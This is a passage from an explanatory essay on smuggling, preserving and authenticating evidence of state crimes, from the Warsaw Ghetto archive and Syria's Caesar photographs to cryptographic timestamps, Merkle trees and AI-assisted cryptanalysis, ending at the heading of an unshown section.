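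Software can also search for contradictions. An investigator would have a model extract the names, dates and places from each page, then compare only the pages that concern the same person or event. Comparing every page with every other would be impractical, because ten million pages make about 50 trillion pairs. If the pages fell into a million groups of ten, there would be only 45 million pairs, which is feasible to check. The investigator needs to find only a few telling contradictions and confirm them by hand, so the forger has to remove them all.

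Several archives already offer chatbots that find documents related to a question and pass them to a language model, which cites them in its answer. Finn and Khosrowi, in *AI assistants in the archive and the lure of ‘instant history’*, think this could help researchers find papers on the same theme that share no keywords. But they warn that the tools can make mistakes and search only what an archive has chosen to digitize. Scanning can also lose clues such as a change of ink halfway down a page, which might be the only sign that someone added a line later.

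## Smuggling and preserving evidence for later trials

Software can find contradictions only in records that still exist. While a regime is in power, people often have to hide evidence or smuggle it abroad, then keep it in a condition that a court will accept years later.

### Burying an archive in the Warsaw Ghetto

In November 1940 the German occupiers of Warsaw sealed the city's Jews into a ghetto. The historian Emanuel Ringelblum organized a secret group there to record what was happening. The group called itself Oyneg Shabes ("enjoyment of the Sabbath") because it met on Saturdays. Its members collected diaries, posters, ration cards and German orders, and in 1942 they sent reports of the mass murder to London through the Polish underground.

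That summer the Germans began deporting the ghetto's inhabitants to the Treblinka death camp, and the group started to bury its papers. Consider the Source New York describes how the teacher Izrael Lichtensztajn and two former students put the first part in ten tin boxes and buried them on 3 August under his old school. In February 1943 he and Ringelblum buried two milk cans of papers under the same building. The group buried a third part under another street on 18 April, the day before the ghetto uprising began.

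Only three of the roughly sixty people who worked on the archive survived the war, according to the Jewish Historical Institute in Warsaw. One of them, Hersh Wasser, knew where the boxes were, and searchers dug them out of the rubble in September 1946. Polish builders found the milk cans by accident in December 1950. Nobody has found the third part, although Yad Vashem notes that people were still looking for it late in the twentieth century.

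Water got into the boxes, and the Jewish Historical Institute's *Discovering second part of Archive* reports that their contents were wet and often mouldy, while the papers in the sealed cans were in excellent condition. The damp stuck whole piles of photographs together, but most of the writing survived. The institute counts almost 21,000 pages in the first part and nearly 8,000 in the second. Glinter, in *Weekly Reader*, gives a total of 35,000, perhaps because he counts pages differently.

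Secrecy protected the archive from informers but also made it easier to lose. With three survivors out of sixty, each member had about a 5% chance of living. If *k* people know where a cache is, and their chances are independent, the probability that at least one survives to point it out is

1 − 0.95^k

If each person who knew the hiding place had an independent 5% chance of surviving, the chance that at least one would survive was about 14% for three people and 40% for ten. In reality, these chances were linked, since two of the survivors, Hersh and Bluma Wasser, were married to each other. Each extra person who knew the hiding place could also have revealed it under torture.

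### The Caesar photographs

Syria's government created some of the strongest evidence against itself. After the uprising began in 2011, military police photographers in Damascus had to photograph the bodies of detainees whom the security agencies had sent to military hospitals. The pictures let officials issue death certificates without showing families the bodies, and confirm to their superiors that prisoners were dead. Numbers on or beside each body identified the prisoner and the security branch that had held him.

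One photographer secretly copied the files onto memory sticks and smuggled them out of his office to a friend, who stored them. He left Syria in August 2013 and became known by the code name Caesar. In February 2025, after Bashar al-Assad fell, he revealed that he was Farid al-Madhan.

The set contains 53,275 photographs, according to Human Rights Watch. More than 28,000 of them show at least 6,786 people who died in government custody, with about four pictures of each body. Most of the others show dead soldiers or the scenes of attacks.

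Three former war crimes prosecutors were the first to examine the photographs, and they published a report in January 2014. The BBC's *Syria conflict* notes that Qatar, which supported Assad's opponents, had commissioned the report. A year later Assad dismissed the pictures as unverified allegations.

Human Rights Watch had received its set of the photographs from an opposition group, so it also had to show that the group had not fabricated them. *If the Dead Could Speak* (2015) describes nine months of checks. Researchers interviewed 33 relatives and friends of 27 victims, and 37 former detainees who had seen people die in custody. They also found four defectors who had worked in the detention centres or military hospitals. Using satellite images, they matched the courtyard in the photographs to a military hospital in Damascus. A former conscript who had carried bodies there recognized the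 place "stone by stone, brick by brick".

The 27 victims are about 0.4% of the dead, so these checks could not identify most of the others. The checks are much better evidence that the set as a whole is genuine, because a forger would have needed to know what the hospital yard looked like and how its staff numbered bodies, and to include real missing people whose relatives would recognize them.

### Carrying out the state's papers

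Long before Assad's officials abandoned their offices in December 2024, Syrians were collecting documents from bases and police stations that the government had lost. From 2012, many of these documents went to the Commission for International Justice and Accountability (CIJA), a private group that Canadian war crimes investigator William Wiley had founded to prepare cases for future trials. Couriers carried the documents through checkpoints and across the border. Amnesty International UK's *Countless Brave Syrian Activists Made The Koblenz Torture Trial Possible* says that some of the activists who smuggled documents were killed, wounded or arrested.

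A document's chain of custody should begin with the person who picks it up. They record the building, room and date and, if possible, photograph the document where it lies. Each later holder signs for it and notes any copying or repair. The Engine Room's *Resources for Human Rights Documenters* explains that the International Criminal Court (ICC) asks for this log in chronological order, along with the identity of the source and the document's original author and recipient.

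A log of everyone who handles a document is hard to keep safely in a war, because a soldier who finds it on a courier learns the other handlers' names. Collectors can use code names and keep the real names abroad, but a court may later want to question the people behind them. Once papers reached the European archive of the Commission for International Justice and Accountability (CIJA), staff scanned them, gave each page a barcode and locked up the originals, so that lawyers could work from copies.

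### The trial in Koblenz

In February 2019 German police arrested Anwar Raslan, a former Syrian intelligence officer who had led interrogations at Branch 251, a detention centre in Damascus. A member of CIJA called the arrest the group's first big success, according to Euronews (2019). Raslan's trial in Koblenz, alongside a lower-ranking officer, Eyad al-Gharib, was the first anywhere for torture by the Syrian state.

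Prosecutors charged Raslan with crimes against humanity, so they had to prove that the torture was part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians. Survivors could describe their cells, but few had seen what ministers and security chiefs wrote to one another. In November 2020, CIJA's Christopher Engels spent two days showing the judges such correspondence, including an instruction to begin a new phase and use force against protesters (*Syrian trial in Germany*).

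The Caesar photographs helped show that Raslan's branch had killed people. Caesar, the photographer, did not testify. The Syria Justice and Accountability Centre's *Trial of Anwar Raslan and Eyad al Gharib* (2022) records that the French journalist Garance Le Caisne, who had interviewed him at length, explained where the files came from and how he had organized them. German judges may hear such second-hand testimony and decide how much weight it deserves. It is weaker than testimony from Caesar because the defence cannot question him.

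The court sentenced al-Gharib to four and a half years in February 2021 for aiding a crime against humanity. In January 2022 it sentenced Raslan to life in prison for his part in 27 murders and the torture of 4,000 people. Prosecutors had charged him with 58 killings. The branch also sent bodies to hospitals where Caesar's unit did not work, so the real number of deaths at the branch was probably much higher.

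Courts elsewhere have used the same material. In 2019 an American judge ordered Syria to pay $302 million for killing the journalist Marie Colvin, partly on the basis of documents from CIJA. French judges also used smuggled evidence when they convicted three senior Syrian officials in their absence in 2024.

### Letting the defence see the evidence

People who hand over documents at great risk often want their identities kept secret. But a fair trial requires prosecutors to disclose evidence that might help the accused. In June 2008 the ICC's judges halted the trial of Thomas Lubanga, a Congolese militia leader, because prosecutors had accepted more than 200 documents, mostly from the United Nations, on condition of confidentiality, and some of them might have helped his defence. The trial went ahead only after the UN agreed to let the judges and the defence see the material.

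An archive that collects evidence for future courts has to be careful about what it promises its sources. It can offer to ask for a source's consent again before releasing their name, or to give judges the unedited document and the defence a copy with the names blacked out. If it promises absolute secrecy, investigators may be able to use the evidence only as a lead to other evidence.

### Saving evidence from the internet

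Much of the evidence from recent wars first appears on social media, where platforms can delete it within minutes. The United Nations human rights office and the University of California, Berkeley, wrote the *Berkeley Protocol*, a manual for investigators who use public online material. It warns that courts cannot rely on information collected or preserved by unsound methods.

The manual divides the work into six phases. For a video of an air strike, an investigator would:

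1. search for posts about the strike and log the searches (online inquiry);
2. judge whether the video looks relevant and reliable enough to keep (preliminary assessment);
3. save the video with its web address, the page's source code, the surrounding comments and the time of capture (collection);
4. store an untouched copy with its hash, and work only on a duplicate (preservation);
5. compare buildings, shadows and weather with maps and other footage (verification);
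6. work out how the video bears on who ordered or carried out the strike (investigative analysis).

A screenshot on an activist's phone would miss most of this. It might still be useful, but a court would have to trust the activist's memory of where it came from.

The Syrian Archive, founded in 2014, and its parent organization, Mnemonic in Berlin, download large numbers of videos that may show human rights abuses. They keep the videos on their own servers and consider requests for copies from courts and investigators. They also check which videos are still online. In 2017 they noticed that YouTube, which had begun using software to find extremist material, was removing Syrian videos very quickly.

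By March 2021 the Syrian Archive had helped restore more than 650,000 removed YouTube videos, which Rudaw describes as only a fraction of those deleted. Nobody can count the full loss, because a comparison with saved copies misses every video that disappeared before anyone saved it. Platforms have good reasons to remove recruitment films and footage of killings, but software has trouble distinguishing a video that celebrates an execution from one that documents it, and some videos do both. In 2017 the ICC issued an arrest warrant for a Libyan commander, Mahmoud al-Werfalli, that relied heavily on videos of executions posted online. EFF's *Documentation of War Crimes Disappeared by Automated Tools* credits the Syrian Archive with finding videos used for an ICC warrant in Libya.

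Restoring a video to YouTube also leaves it under YouTube's control. It would be better if platforms hid such material from the public and kept it for investigators, though somebody would have to decide which investigators may see it.

### Testing the Xinjiang Police Files

Investigators sometimes receive files with no usable chain of custody. In 2022 the German researcher Adrian Zenz published the Xinjiang Police Files, which an anonymous hacker had taken from police computers in western China. They included internal speeches, orders for guarding the camps where China held Uyghurs, and more than 2,800 photographs of detainees. Most dated from 2017 and 2018. According to ICIJ, Zenz shared the files with 14 news organizations.

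Nobody could question the hacker, so Zenz checked whether the files agreed with each other and with outside sources. VOA reports that he sorted the photographs by age, sex and place, using the identity numbers attached to them, and compared those numbers with other lists. A Chinese identity number contains its holder's date of birth and sex, so a forger would have had to match thousands of faces to the right numbers. Zenz also examined the dates and camera serial numbers stored in some of the image files, and compared the speeches with internal documents leaked earlier.

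The Libertarian Institute's *Credibility and the ‘Xinjiang Police Files’* objected that it was unclear how peer review had established the files' authenticity. The journal that published Zenz's article replied that two academic reviewers had seen the metadata. The objection is fair, since reviewers assess an argument and do not usually examine evidence forensically, but it does not explain how a forger could have made so many details agree.

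Zenz also defended the files' authenticity by telling DW's *China* that faking so many images would be even harder than faking documents. That argument is much weaker now because image generators became widely available within months. Anyone assessing a similar leak today would have to rely much more on identity numbers and on relatives who recognize a face.

### Selection, payment and private investigators

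Smuggled collections are never a fair sample of what a state produced. CIJA got papers from places Assad's forces had lost, often with the help of armed groups that had their own crimes to hide. Such a collection may be good proof that an order existed without reliably showing that nobody cancelled it. The Caesar set is less open to the charge of biased selection than most, because it includes many pictures of dead soldiers that did not help the opposition's case.

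Couriers need money for fuel and somewhere safe to stay, but paying by the document gives people a reason to forge documents or take foolish risks to obtain them. Relying on local intermediaries is also risky. In the 2012 Lubanga judgment, ICC judges criticized prosecutors for leaving too much of the investigation to intermediaries, some of whom might have persuaded witnesses to lie. The judges convicted Lubanga on other evidence.

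Critics also object to private groups doing a prosecutor's job. The ICC's prosecutor must by law look for evidence of innocence as well as guilt, while a private group answers mainly to its board and donors. But in Syria, waiting for a public investigator would have meant losing the evidence. Foreign police could not enter government territory, and in May 2014 Russia and China vetoed a proposal to send the case to the ICC. The UN did not create its own body to collect evidence on Syria until the end of 2016. In Koblenz, public prosecutors still chose the charges and judges tested the documents, which answers much of the objection.

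### When the main funder stops paying

CIJA depended on money from the United States and European governments. Yale University's Humanitarian Research Lab also received government money, which later stopped. From 2022 the US State Department paid the lab to track Ukrainian children whom Russia had taken from occupied territory. The lab's director told CNN, in a report carried by KEYT, that its work had supported six ICC indictments, two of them over the abductions.

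Early in 2025 the Trump administration ended the contract as part of its spending cuts, and the researchers lost access to their database. Human Rights Watch warned in *Trump Administration Shutters Research Lab Tracking Stolen Ukrainian Children* (2025) that this might have compromised evidence of war crimes. The State Department then briefly restored funding so that the lab could transfer its data, including to Europol, the European Union's police agency. Fratsyvir (2025) reported in *With only 2 weeks of funding left, US group tracking Russian abduction* that by June the database covered more than 30,000 children and the lab was preparing to close.

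Private donations kept the lab open. On 30 November 2026 it published a new count of 38,601 children. h.ua's *Yale HRL* (2026) calls this a documented minimum, while The Intellectualist's *Russia Took Tens of Thousands of Ukrainian Children* (2026) calls it a maximum. Russia has not handed over the lists that could settle the matter. On 3 December, Stanovych's *Ukraine has returned 2,881 children Russia deported or forcibly transferred since 2022* (2026) reported that the lab could run out of money around Christmas.

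The existing evidence has a good chance of surviving because it was transferred to Europol. But children grow up, move and receive new names, so the records become less useful for finding them every year. In 2025, one decision in Washington cut off both the lab's income and its access to the data. Several smaller funders and a copy controlled by the researchers would have reduced the risk of losing both at once.

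### Claims that evidence is AI-generated

A defendant can now dismiss a video like those in Mnemonic's archive as a deepfake, hoping to benefit from the liar's dividend. Courts have so far mostly asked for some reason to believe such a claim. In a 2025 Ontario case, *R. v. Medow*, a man accused of assaulting a police officer disputed footage from the officer's body camera and patrol car. The judge accepted that deepfakes exist but rejected the unsupported claim that someone had manipulated the recordings. According to *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence* (Lee, 2026), Canadian judges are to take the same approach under new guidance, neither accepting such claims automatically nor dismissing them without consideration.

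In American federal courts, the side that offers a recording normally needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find it genuine. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), a group of judges and lawyers, has drafted a stricter procedure for suspected AI fakes. Under the draft, the party that objects must first produce enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that AI fabricated the item. If it succeeds, the other side must convince the judge that the item is more likely than not authentic.

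If a court applied the first step to a smuggled photograph, a defendant could not challenge the picture simply by calling it fake. If he called an expert who had found signs of AI generation, the prosecution would need more than a witness who believed the picture was real. It would want the original file and its custody log, or independent checks like those on the Caesar photographs.

The committee decided in May 2026 not to propose the rule yet because courts had seen few cases. Of 931 federal judges who answered a survey, only 15 (1.6%) had dealt with a deepfake issue. The committee also noted that judges can already stop lawyers from making baseless claims to juries that no recording can be trusted. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Meta warned in October that fakes are hard to detect in court. A month later,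 Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reported that officials were moving towards shelving their AI rules.

The small number of cases may understate how often forged evidence reaches court, because judges can report only the forgeries that somebody has discovered. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a federal case in Texas in which prosecutors obtained an indictment with fabricated recordings from an informant. They later dropped the case, and nobody has established whether the informant used AI. The rule-makers learned of the case because a judge mentioned it in the survey.

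## Cryptographic timestamps and tamper-evident archives

An investigator who saves a video of an air strike also stores its hash, so that a court can check that nobody has altered the file since. But the defence can still ask when the investigator calculated the hash. Anyone can change a file's computer-generated date, and a forger who made the video last week could hash it and record any date.

In the early 1990s, cryptographers developed a method for proving that a file existed by a certain date, even if nobody trusts the person who holds it. Archives can use the same method to become *tamper-evident*, meaning that outsiders can detect any later alteration, though they may be unable to prevent it.

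### What a hash has to do

SHA-256, the most widely used hash function today, turns a file of any size into a number with 256 binary digits. Changing one comma in the file changes about half of those digits.

*How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) requires a hash function that is quick to compute and for which it is practically impossible to find a *collision*, two different files with the same hash. Collisions must exist because there are more possible files than hashes, but finding one for SHA-256 by trial and error would take about 2^128 attempts, or some ten billion billion years at a trillion attempts a second. Making a false file that matches a particular genuine file would take about 2^256 attempts.

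An archive can also publish hashes of secret documents, because there is no practical way to recover a file from its hash. Very short records are an exception. If an entry consists only of a name and the word "informer", someone could hash every name in the phone book with that word and look for matches. Archivists can prevent this by adding a long random number to each record before hashing it.

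### Linked timestamps and newspaper notices

The simplest way to prove a document's age is to leave a copy with a timestamping service, but the service would see the document and might lose it. Sending only the hash solves both problems if the service adds the time and returns a *digital signature*, a code that it computes with a secret key and anyone can check with the matching public key. But a dishonest service could still sign a false date.

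Haber and Stornetta prevented this by linking each customer's certificate to the one before. If Ana, Boris and Chen submit documents in that order, Boris's certificate contains his document's hash, the time, and information from Ana's certificate. Chen's certificate contains information from Boris's. The service also tells Boris that Chen came next. Anyone who doubts Boris's date can ask Chen for her certificate and check that it contains Boris's hash, then ask the customer after her, and so on.

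To back-date a new document, the service would have to insert it between certificates that other people already hold. It also cannot give a document a future date, because the certificate would need information from requests that nobody has made yet. It could still invent a chain of false certificates long enough that even the most suspicious challenger would give up checking it.

*Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping* (Bayer, Haber and Stornetta, 1992) suggested printing a hash in a newspaper advertisement, which makes a false chain much harder to pass off. Libraries in many places keep old newspapers on microfilm, and a forger would have to alter every copy. The company Surety has used these ideas since 1995. Decentralized Thoughts' *The first blockchain or how to time-stamp a digital document* (2020) includes photographs of Haber in 2018 with Surety's latest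 hash circled in the New York Times.

The 1991 paper also describes a version with no central service. The document's hash selects *k* witnesses from a public list, effectively at random, and each of them signs the time. A forger has to keep changing the document until its hash happens to select only accomplices. If a fraction *f* of the people on the list are corrupt, this takes on average

(1/f)^k attempts

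Even if 90% of the people on the list are corrupt, a forger would need about 8 × 10^22 attempts to get past 500 witnesses. But if everyone on the list lives under the same secret police, the corrupt fraction *f* may be 1, and the forger would then succeed on the first attempt.

### A Merkle tree by hand

No newspaper will print a separate hash for every document in an archive. Bayer and colleagues therefore combined many hashes into one, using a structure that the cryptographer Ralph Merkle had devised for another purpose.

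A toy version fits on the back of an envelope. Suppose that four records have the hashes 17, 42, 85 and 63. To combine two hashes, multiply the left one by 3 and the right one by 7, add the results and keep the last two digits:

Records 1 and 2: 3 × 17 + 7 × 42 = 345, which gives 45

Records 3 and 4: 3 × 85 + 7 × 63 = 696, which gives 96

Both pairs: 3 × 45 + 7 × 96 = 807, which gives 07

The archive prints 07, the *root* of the tree, in a newspaper. Years later a reader doubts record 3. The archive gives her the record, the neighbouring hash 63 and the hash of the other pair, 45. She hashes the record herself and gets 85. Combining 85 with 63 gives 96, and combining 45 with 96 gives 07, which matches the newspaper. If someone had altered the record so that its hash was 86, she would have got 99 and then 28 instead of 07.

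She does not need to see the other three records, which may be secret or lost. The toy rule has only a hundred possible results, so a forger would soon find a false record that matched, but that search is infeasible with 256-bit hashes.

Each doubling of the archive adds one hash to the proof, so the proof for one record among *N* needs about log₂ *N* hashes. In an archive of a million records, the proof needs 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. For the 80 million pages of Guatemala's police archive, the proof for any one page would need 27 hashes, or 864 bytes.

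### Logs that can only grow

The largest public use of Merkle trees is to protect websites. A browser checks a site's identity using a certificate signed by a company called a certificate authority. In 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued false certificates, including one for Google. Someone used the Google certificate to intercept traffic from about 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all in Iran.

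Google's engineers responded with Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs of certificates. Chrome and Safari reject a certificate unless it comes with proof that its issuer submitted it to such logs. A bank can then search the logs for certificates it never requested.

The operator of a log adds new records at the end and signs each new root. Auditors need to know that the operator has not changed anything older. Suppose the toy log had the root 07 yesterday and has since gained four records, whose combined hash is 31. The new root is

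3 × 07 + 7 × 31 = 238, which gives 38

An auditor who wrote down 07 yesterday needs only the number 31 to check that the old log is the first half of the new one. In a real log, this check also takes at most a few dozen hashes, however many records there are.

A dishonest operator could get around the checks on an append-only log by keeping two logs. An election commission, for instance, might show one set of polling-station results to the public and another to foreign observers. Each log would pass the checks, so nobody would notice unless the two groups compared the logs' root hashes.

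*Witnesses* make that comparison routine. A witness is an outside organization that remembers the last root it signed and signs a new one only after checking that the log has merely grown. Users accept a root if at least *k* of the *n* witnesses have signed it. For two conflicting roots to pass, the number of witnesses who signed both must be at least

2k − n

With ten witnesses and a threshold of seven, the operator needs four dishonest ones. If all ten are based in the same capital, a single minister might be able to get four of them to cooperate.

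### Systems in use

Commercial and public timestamp services mostly sign a hash together with the time. This simple method is quick, and courts understand it. European Union law presumes that a stamp from an approved service is accurate, so anyone who disputes the date has to show it is wrong. The user still has to trust the service and its protection of the signing key.

OpenTimestamps, a free system, removes most of the need for that trust. It gathers many users' hashes into a Merkle tree and puts the root into a Bitcoin transaction. Thousands of computers around the world hold copies of the Bitcoin ledger, and rewriting an old entry would require repeating an enormous amount of computation. The dates are accurate to within a few hours, which is enough for most historical records. In 2017 the system's creator, Peter Todd, used one transaction to stamp about 750 million files held by the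 Internet Archive.

Estonia adopted linked timestamps for state registries after cyberattacks in 2007. A local company, Guardtime, combines hashes from health, property, inheritance and other records and publishes the combined hash in newspapers. A clerk who secretly changed an entry would leave a mismatch that an auditor could find. The system would have helped Nicaragua's exiles much less, because their government announced that it was stripping them of their nationality.

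Camera makers have adopted C2PA, a standard named after the coalition of technology and media companies behind it. The camera signs each picture as it takes it, and compatible software adds a signed account of later edits. Many websites strip this information from uploaded pictures, and a camera will also sign a photograph of a screen. In 2025 a photographer discovered that one Nikon model could be made to sign a picture taken by a different camera, and Nikon revoked all the certificates it had issued for the service.

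LOCKSS, the system in which libraries' computers vote on damaged copies of journals, also restores lost text, which a timestamp cannot do. A library that calls a vote sends the others a random number, and each must hash that number together with its copy, so a library that had lost the journal but kept its old hash could not answer. The system suits archives well because it does not rely on any secret key that would have to stay safe for decades, but the libraries must keep full copies and compare them for as long as they want the protection.

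### What a timestamp cannot prove

A cryptographic timestamp shows that a file existed by a certain date, but not that its contents are true. The false post-mortem on Stalin's comrade Sergo Ordzhonikidze, for example, could have been given a valid timestamp.

Timestamping helps if records are stamped before anyone knows which ones will matter. Haber and Stornetta call such records "tamper-unpredictable". If a police station stamps its custody log every night and a prisoner's death becomes a scandal a month later, the commander cannot rewrite the prisoner's entry undetected. He can still falsify the entry before it is stamped, but he has to guess what other evidence will turn up.

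A more careful official could timestamp two sets of minutes for the same meeting, one in which the minister approves an operation and one in which he objects, and later produce whichever is more useful. This is riskier if each office must keep a single numbered log, because an investigator would see two entries for the meeting and could demand both documents.

Timestamps do not protect records against deletion, because nobody can rebuild a file from its hash. Shapiro and Mattmann recall that Slovenia struck more than 18,000 people off its register of residents in 1992 and in many cases destroyed their papers. A timestamped register could have shown when each entry disappeared, but those people would still have needed copies to prove what their entries had contained.

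Haber and Stornetta suggested adding the hash of every document to a daily log and timestamping the log, so that later readers could tell which documents were missing. South Africa's intelligence service deleted references from its index. It could not have passed off a shortened log as complete if a newspaper had already published the root hash of the full one.

Officials who give orders by telephone leave no record to timestamp. Certificate Transparency suggests a partial remedy, because browsers treat an unlogged certificate as invalid. A state could similarly declare that a land transfer or detention order has no force until it is in a public log, and banks and courts could refuse to act on unlogged transfers. Secret detention is harder to prevent this way, since the people who order it do not expect anyone to ask for the paperwork.

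### Stolen keys and ageing algorithms

A security service that seizes a timestamping company's secret key can sign new stamps with any past date. The hashes printed in newspapers and the links between certificates do not depend on that key, so they still expose a false date. Timestamps can also protect ordinary digital signatures. Bayer and colleagues point out that if a signed document was stamped before the signer's key was stolen, the signature remains good evidence, because only the rightful owner could have made it then. However, it is difficult to establish when the theft happened.

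The hash functions behind these timestamps can also fail. In 1991 Haber and Stornetta mentioned MD4 as a hash function that seemed reasonably secure. Within five years the German cryptographer Hans Dobbertin could produce collisions for it on an ordinary PC. Researchers published a collision for one of its successors, SHA-1, in 2017.

AI has made such failures harder to predict. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. HAWK was a candidate for an American standard and had survived two years of expert review. Claude Mythos Preview, guided by a researcher who was not a specialist in the field, found an unexploited symmetry in HAWK's mathematics after about 60 hours of work, which cost roughly $100,000. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack reduced the expected work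 needed to recover a secret key from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million.

HAWK was still experimental, and nobody's timestamps depended on it. Its larger versions remain impractical to attack, and the attack method does not work on the other candidates. But an archive that had adopted HAWK early would have lost much of its safety margin in less than three days.

RSA, a much older signature scheme, depends on the difficulty of finding two prime numbers from their product. On 19 September 2026 Stephen Weis of Anthropic used Claude to factor RSA-896, a 270-digit test number, and posted the two primes in *RSA-896* (2026). The tracking site *Is RSA broken?* (2026) attributes the record to faster graphics-processor software running a known method. It estimates that breaking a 2,048-bit key, a common size today, would take about 35 billion times as much work. Older 1,024-bit keys are in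 more danger. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the agents found cheaper attacks on them in November.

Suppose a service signed its timestamps in 2003 with a 1,024-bit key. Those timestamps are still accurate, but once somebody can work out the key, they can produce new ones dated 2003 that a judge cannot tell from the genuine ones.

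More widely used signatures may be at risk too. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that unreleased models had helped their researchers find weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms, but said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new American standards for cryptography that resists quantum computers.

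Valsorda's *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026) infers from a US government warning issued three days earlier that 256-bit elliptic curves, the basis of many modern signatures, are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. The warning still allows RSA as a stopgap, and SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026) takes this as a sign that AI has made no progress on factoring. However, Tsai's *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (2026) quotes Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had received a briefing and told people to assume that RSA was affected too.

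If Valsorda is right, archivists should worry about certificate logs and C2PA pictures, many of which carry signatures of this kind. The list of suspect algorithms he quotes includes no hash functions, so there is no new reason to doubt a SHA-256 root printed in an old newspaper. OpenTimestamps should also hold up better than Bitcoin payments, because its dates depend on hashes and computing work, while payments depend on elliptic-curve signatures.

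### Renewing old stamps

Archivists can keep an old timestamp useful by adding a new one, made with a stronger method, before the old method fails. Haber and Stornetta first proposed timestamping the old certificate. A year later, with Bayer, they corrected the plan so that the new timestamp covers the document and the certificate together. If the old hash function breaks, a forger may be able to produce two documents that fit the same certificate, and a new timestamp on the certificate alone would cover both.

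Renewing the timestamps means rereading every file, which takes little computing time. If each page of the Guatemalan police archive were a one-megabyte scan, a computer that read 500 megabytes a second could hash all 80 million in about two days. It is harder to ensure that somebody still has the exact files and remembers to renew the timestamps every decade or so. A hostile government could let the protection lapse by cutting the staff responsible, unless people abroad renewed the timestamps on their own copies.

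Archivists also may not learn of a weakness in time. AI companies and the US government knew about the latest ones before the public did, and an intelligence service that found another would probably keep it secret. Renewing timestamps on a fixed schedule reduces the danger. Using two unrelated hash functions from the start helps more, because a forger then needs a single false document that matches the original under both. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, similarly recommends that encryption and signature systems combine schemes with different mathematical foundations and make each scheme easy to replace.

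### Fingerprinting existing archives now

In 2024, Shapiro and Mattmann proposed that AI companies timestamp newspaper archives and other primary sources before forgery becomes even easier, though they left open who would pay. The companies had already copied much of the world's digital media to train their models. Nobody would have to publish the documents, since a hash is enough for comparison, and this would avoid much of the copyright trouble that restricted Google's scanning of library books.

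Timestamping material that is already digital takes few resources. The SHA-256 hashes of a billion pages would fill 32 gigabytes, which fits on a phone, and Todd's 2017 transaction shows that one stamp can cover hundreds of millions of files. Scanning paper takes far more resources, so an archive that waits to timestamp anything until it has digitized everything will needlessly leave its existing scans unprotected.

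Shapiro and Mattmann expected their collection to make later forgeries "instantly detectable", which is too optimistic. A document whose hash is missing from the collection may be forged, or it may be a genuine page that nobody had scanned. The Guatemalan police archive would have looked suspicious for this reason when it was discovered. Cropping a picture or saving it in another format also changes its hash, so most honest copies on the web would fail to match. Looser fingerprints can tolerate small changes, but they could also miss a forgery that changes only one name on a list.

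A match is much more informative, since it shows that the file is at least as old as the stamp. If a photograph from 1975 is stamped in 2026, someone could have altered the photograph during the fifty years before, the last few with cheap AI tools, but the stamp rules out forgery with the tools of 2030. Each year of delay makes the stamp less useful, which is the best argument for starting immediately.

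AI companies are a poor choice to run the collection alone. They often strip formatting from training text and discard duplicates, so their version may not match the file an archive holds. A single company could also alter or withdraw the list. Archives could instead hash their own scans and publish the root hashes in several countries.

Governments that keep their archives closed are unlikely to timestamp them, but people who hold copies abroad can timestamp those without permission. The University of Texas could timestamp its scans of the Guatemalan police files, and the European Union could do the same with its copies of Kosovo's registers. If a later government produced a different version and accused the foreign holder of tampering, the timestamp would show that the foreign copy had not changed since before the dispute began.

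## Does losing the record make a regime harder to remove?

Even a record that nobody can dispute does not remove a government by itself. The argument that lost records help a regime stay in power has four steps:

1. To remove a regime, many people need to know what it has done, and to know that others know it too.
2. To punish its officials or return what they took, a court needs proof.
3. Without proof, officials have less to fear and opponents find it harder to act together.
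4. So a regime that destroys or monopolizes records lowers the chance of reversal.

When records are missing, courts lack proof, which mainly makes it harder to undo what a regime did. Whether missing records keep a ruler in office depends on how they affect protesters and the officials around him.

### What protesters need to know

A protester will probably be arrested in a crowd of fifty but not in a crowd of half a million, so her decision to join depends on how many others she expects to come. Hollyer, Rosendorff and Vreeland argue in *Information, Democracy, and Autocracy* that mass action requires shared information, which tells people what others believe. A man who loses his job may blame bad luck, but if the newspapers report 25% unemployment, he learns that the problem is national and that other readers know it too.

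To test this, the three political scientists measured how many of 240 economic and social series each government supplied to the World Bank between 1980 and 2010. Among autocracies, an increase of one standard deviation in this measure went with a 40 to 50% higher risk that a revolt or a transition to democracy would end the regime. Strikes and demonstrations were also more common in autocracies that supplied more data, but coups were rarer.

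These are correlations, and in some versions of the calculation the main result could be due to chance. The measure also varies much more between autocracies than within one over time, so it is weak evidence about what happens when a particular government stops publishing. *Information, Democracy, and Autocracy* also finds that when an autocratic regime falls, a new despotic regime usually replaces it.

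The result supports the first step of the argument for published statistics, but not for other records, since a government could publish all 240 series and still burn every arrest record. People can also learn what others think without any document. The East Germans who marched through Leipzig in October 1989, for example, could see the size of the crowd.

Trials may also bring people onto the streets. For *The Paradox of Punishing for a Democratic Future* (López and Dancy, 2026), Rachel López interviewed more than two dozen Guatemalan judges, prosecutors and human rights lawyers. Many of the human rights defenders had hoped trials would discredit the country's military elite. In 2023 an anti-corruption candidate, Bernardo Arévalo, unexpectedly won the presidency, and his opponents then used criminal proceedings to try to keep him from taking office.

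López and Dancy also compared prosecutions of state officials around the world from 1970 to 2020. Convictions were associated with more pro-democracy demonstrations, but prosecutions in general were not. This is some reason to think evidence matters, since a prosecutor without it is less likely to win a conviction. Prosecutions and convictions were also associated with more political polarization, and trials had little effect on elections or judicial independence. A dictator who controls the courts can usually prevent such trials, so the findings are more relevant to protecting a democracy than to creating one.

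### Proof that nobody uses

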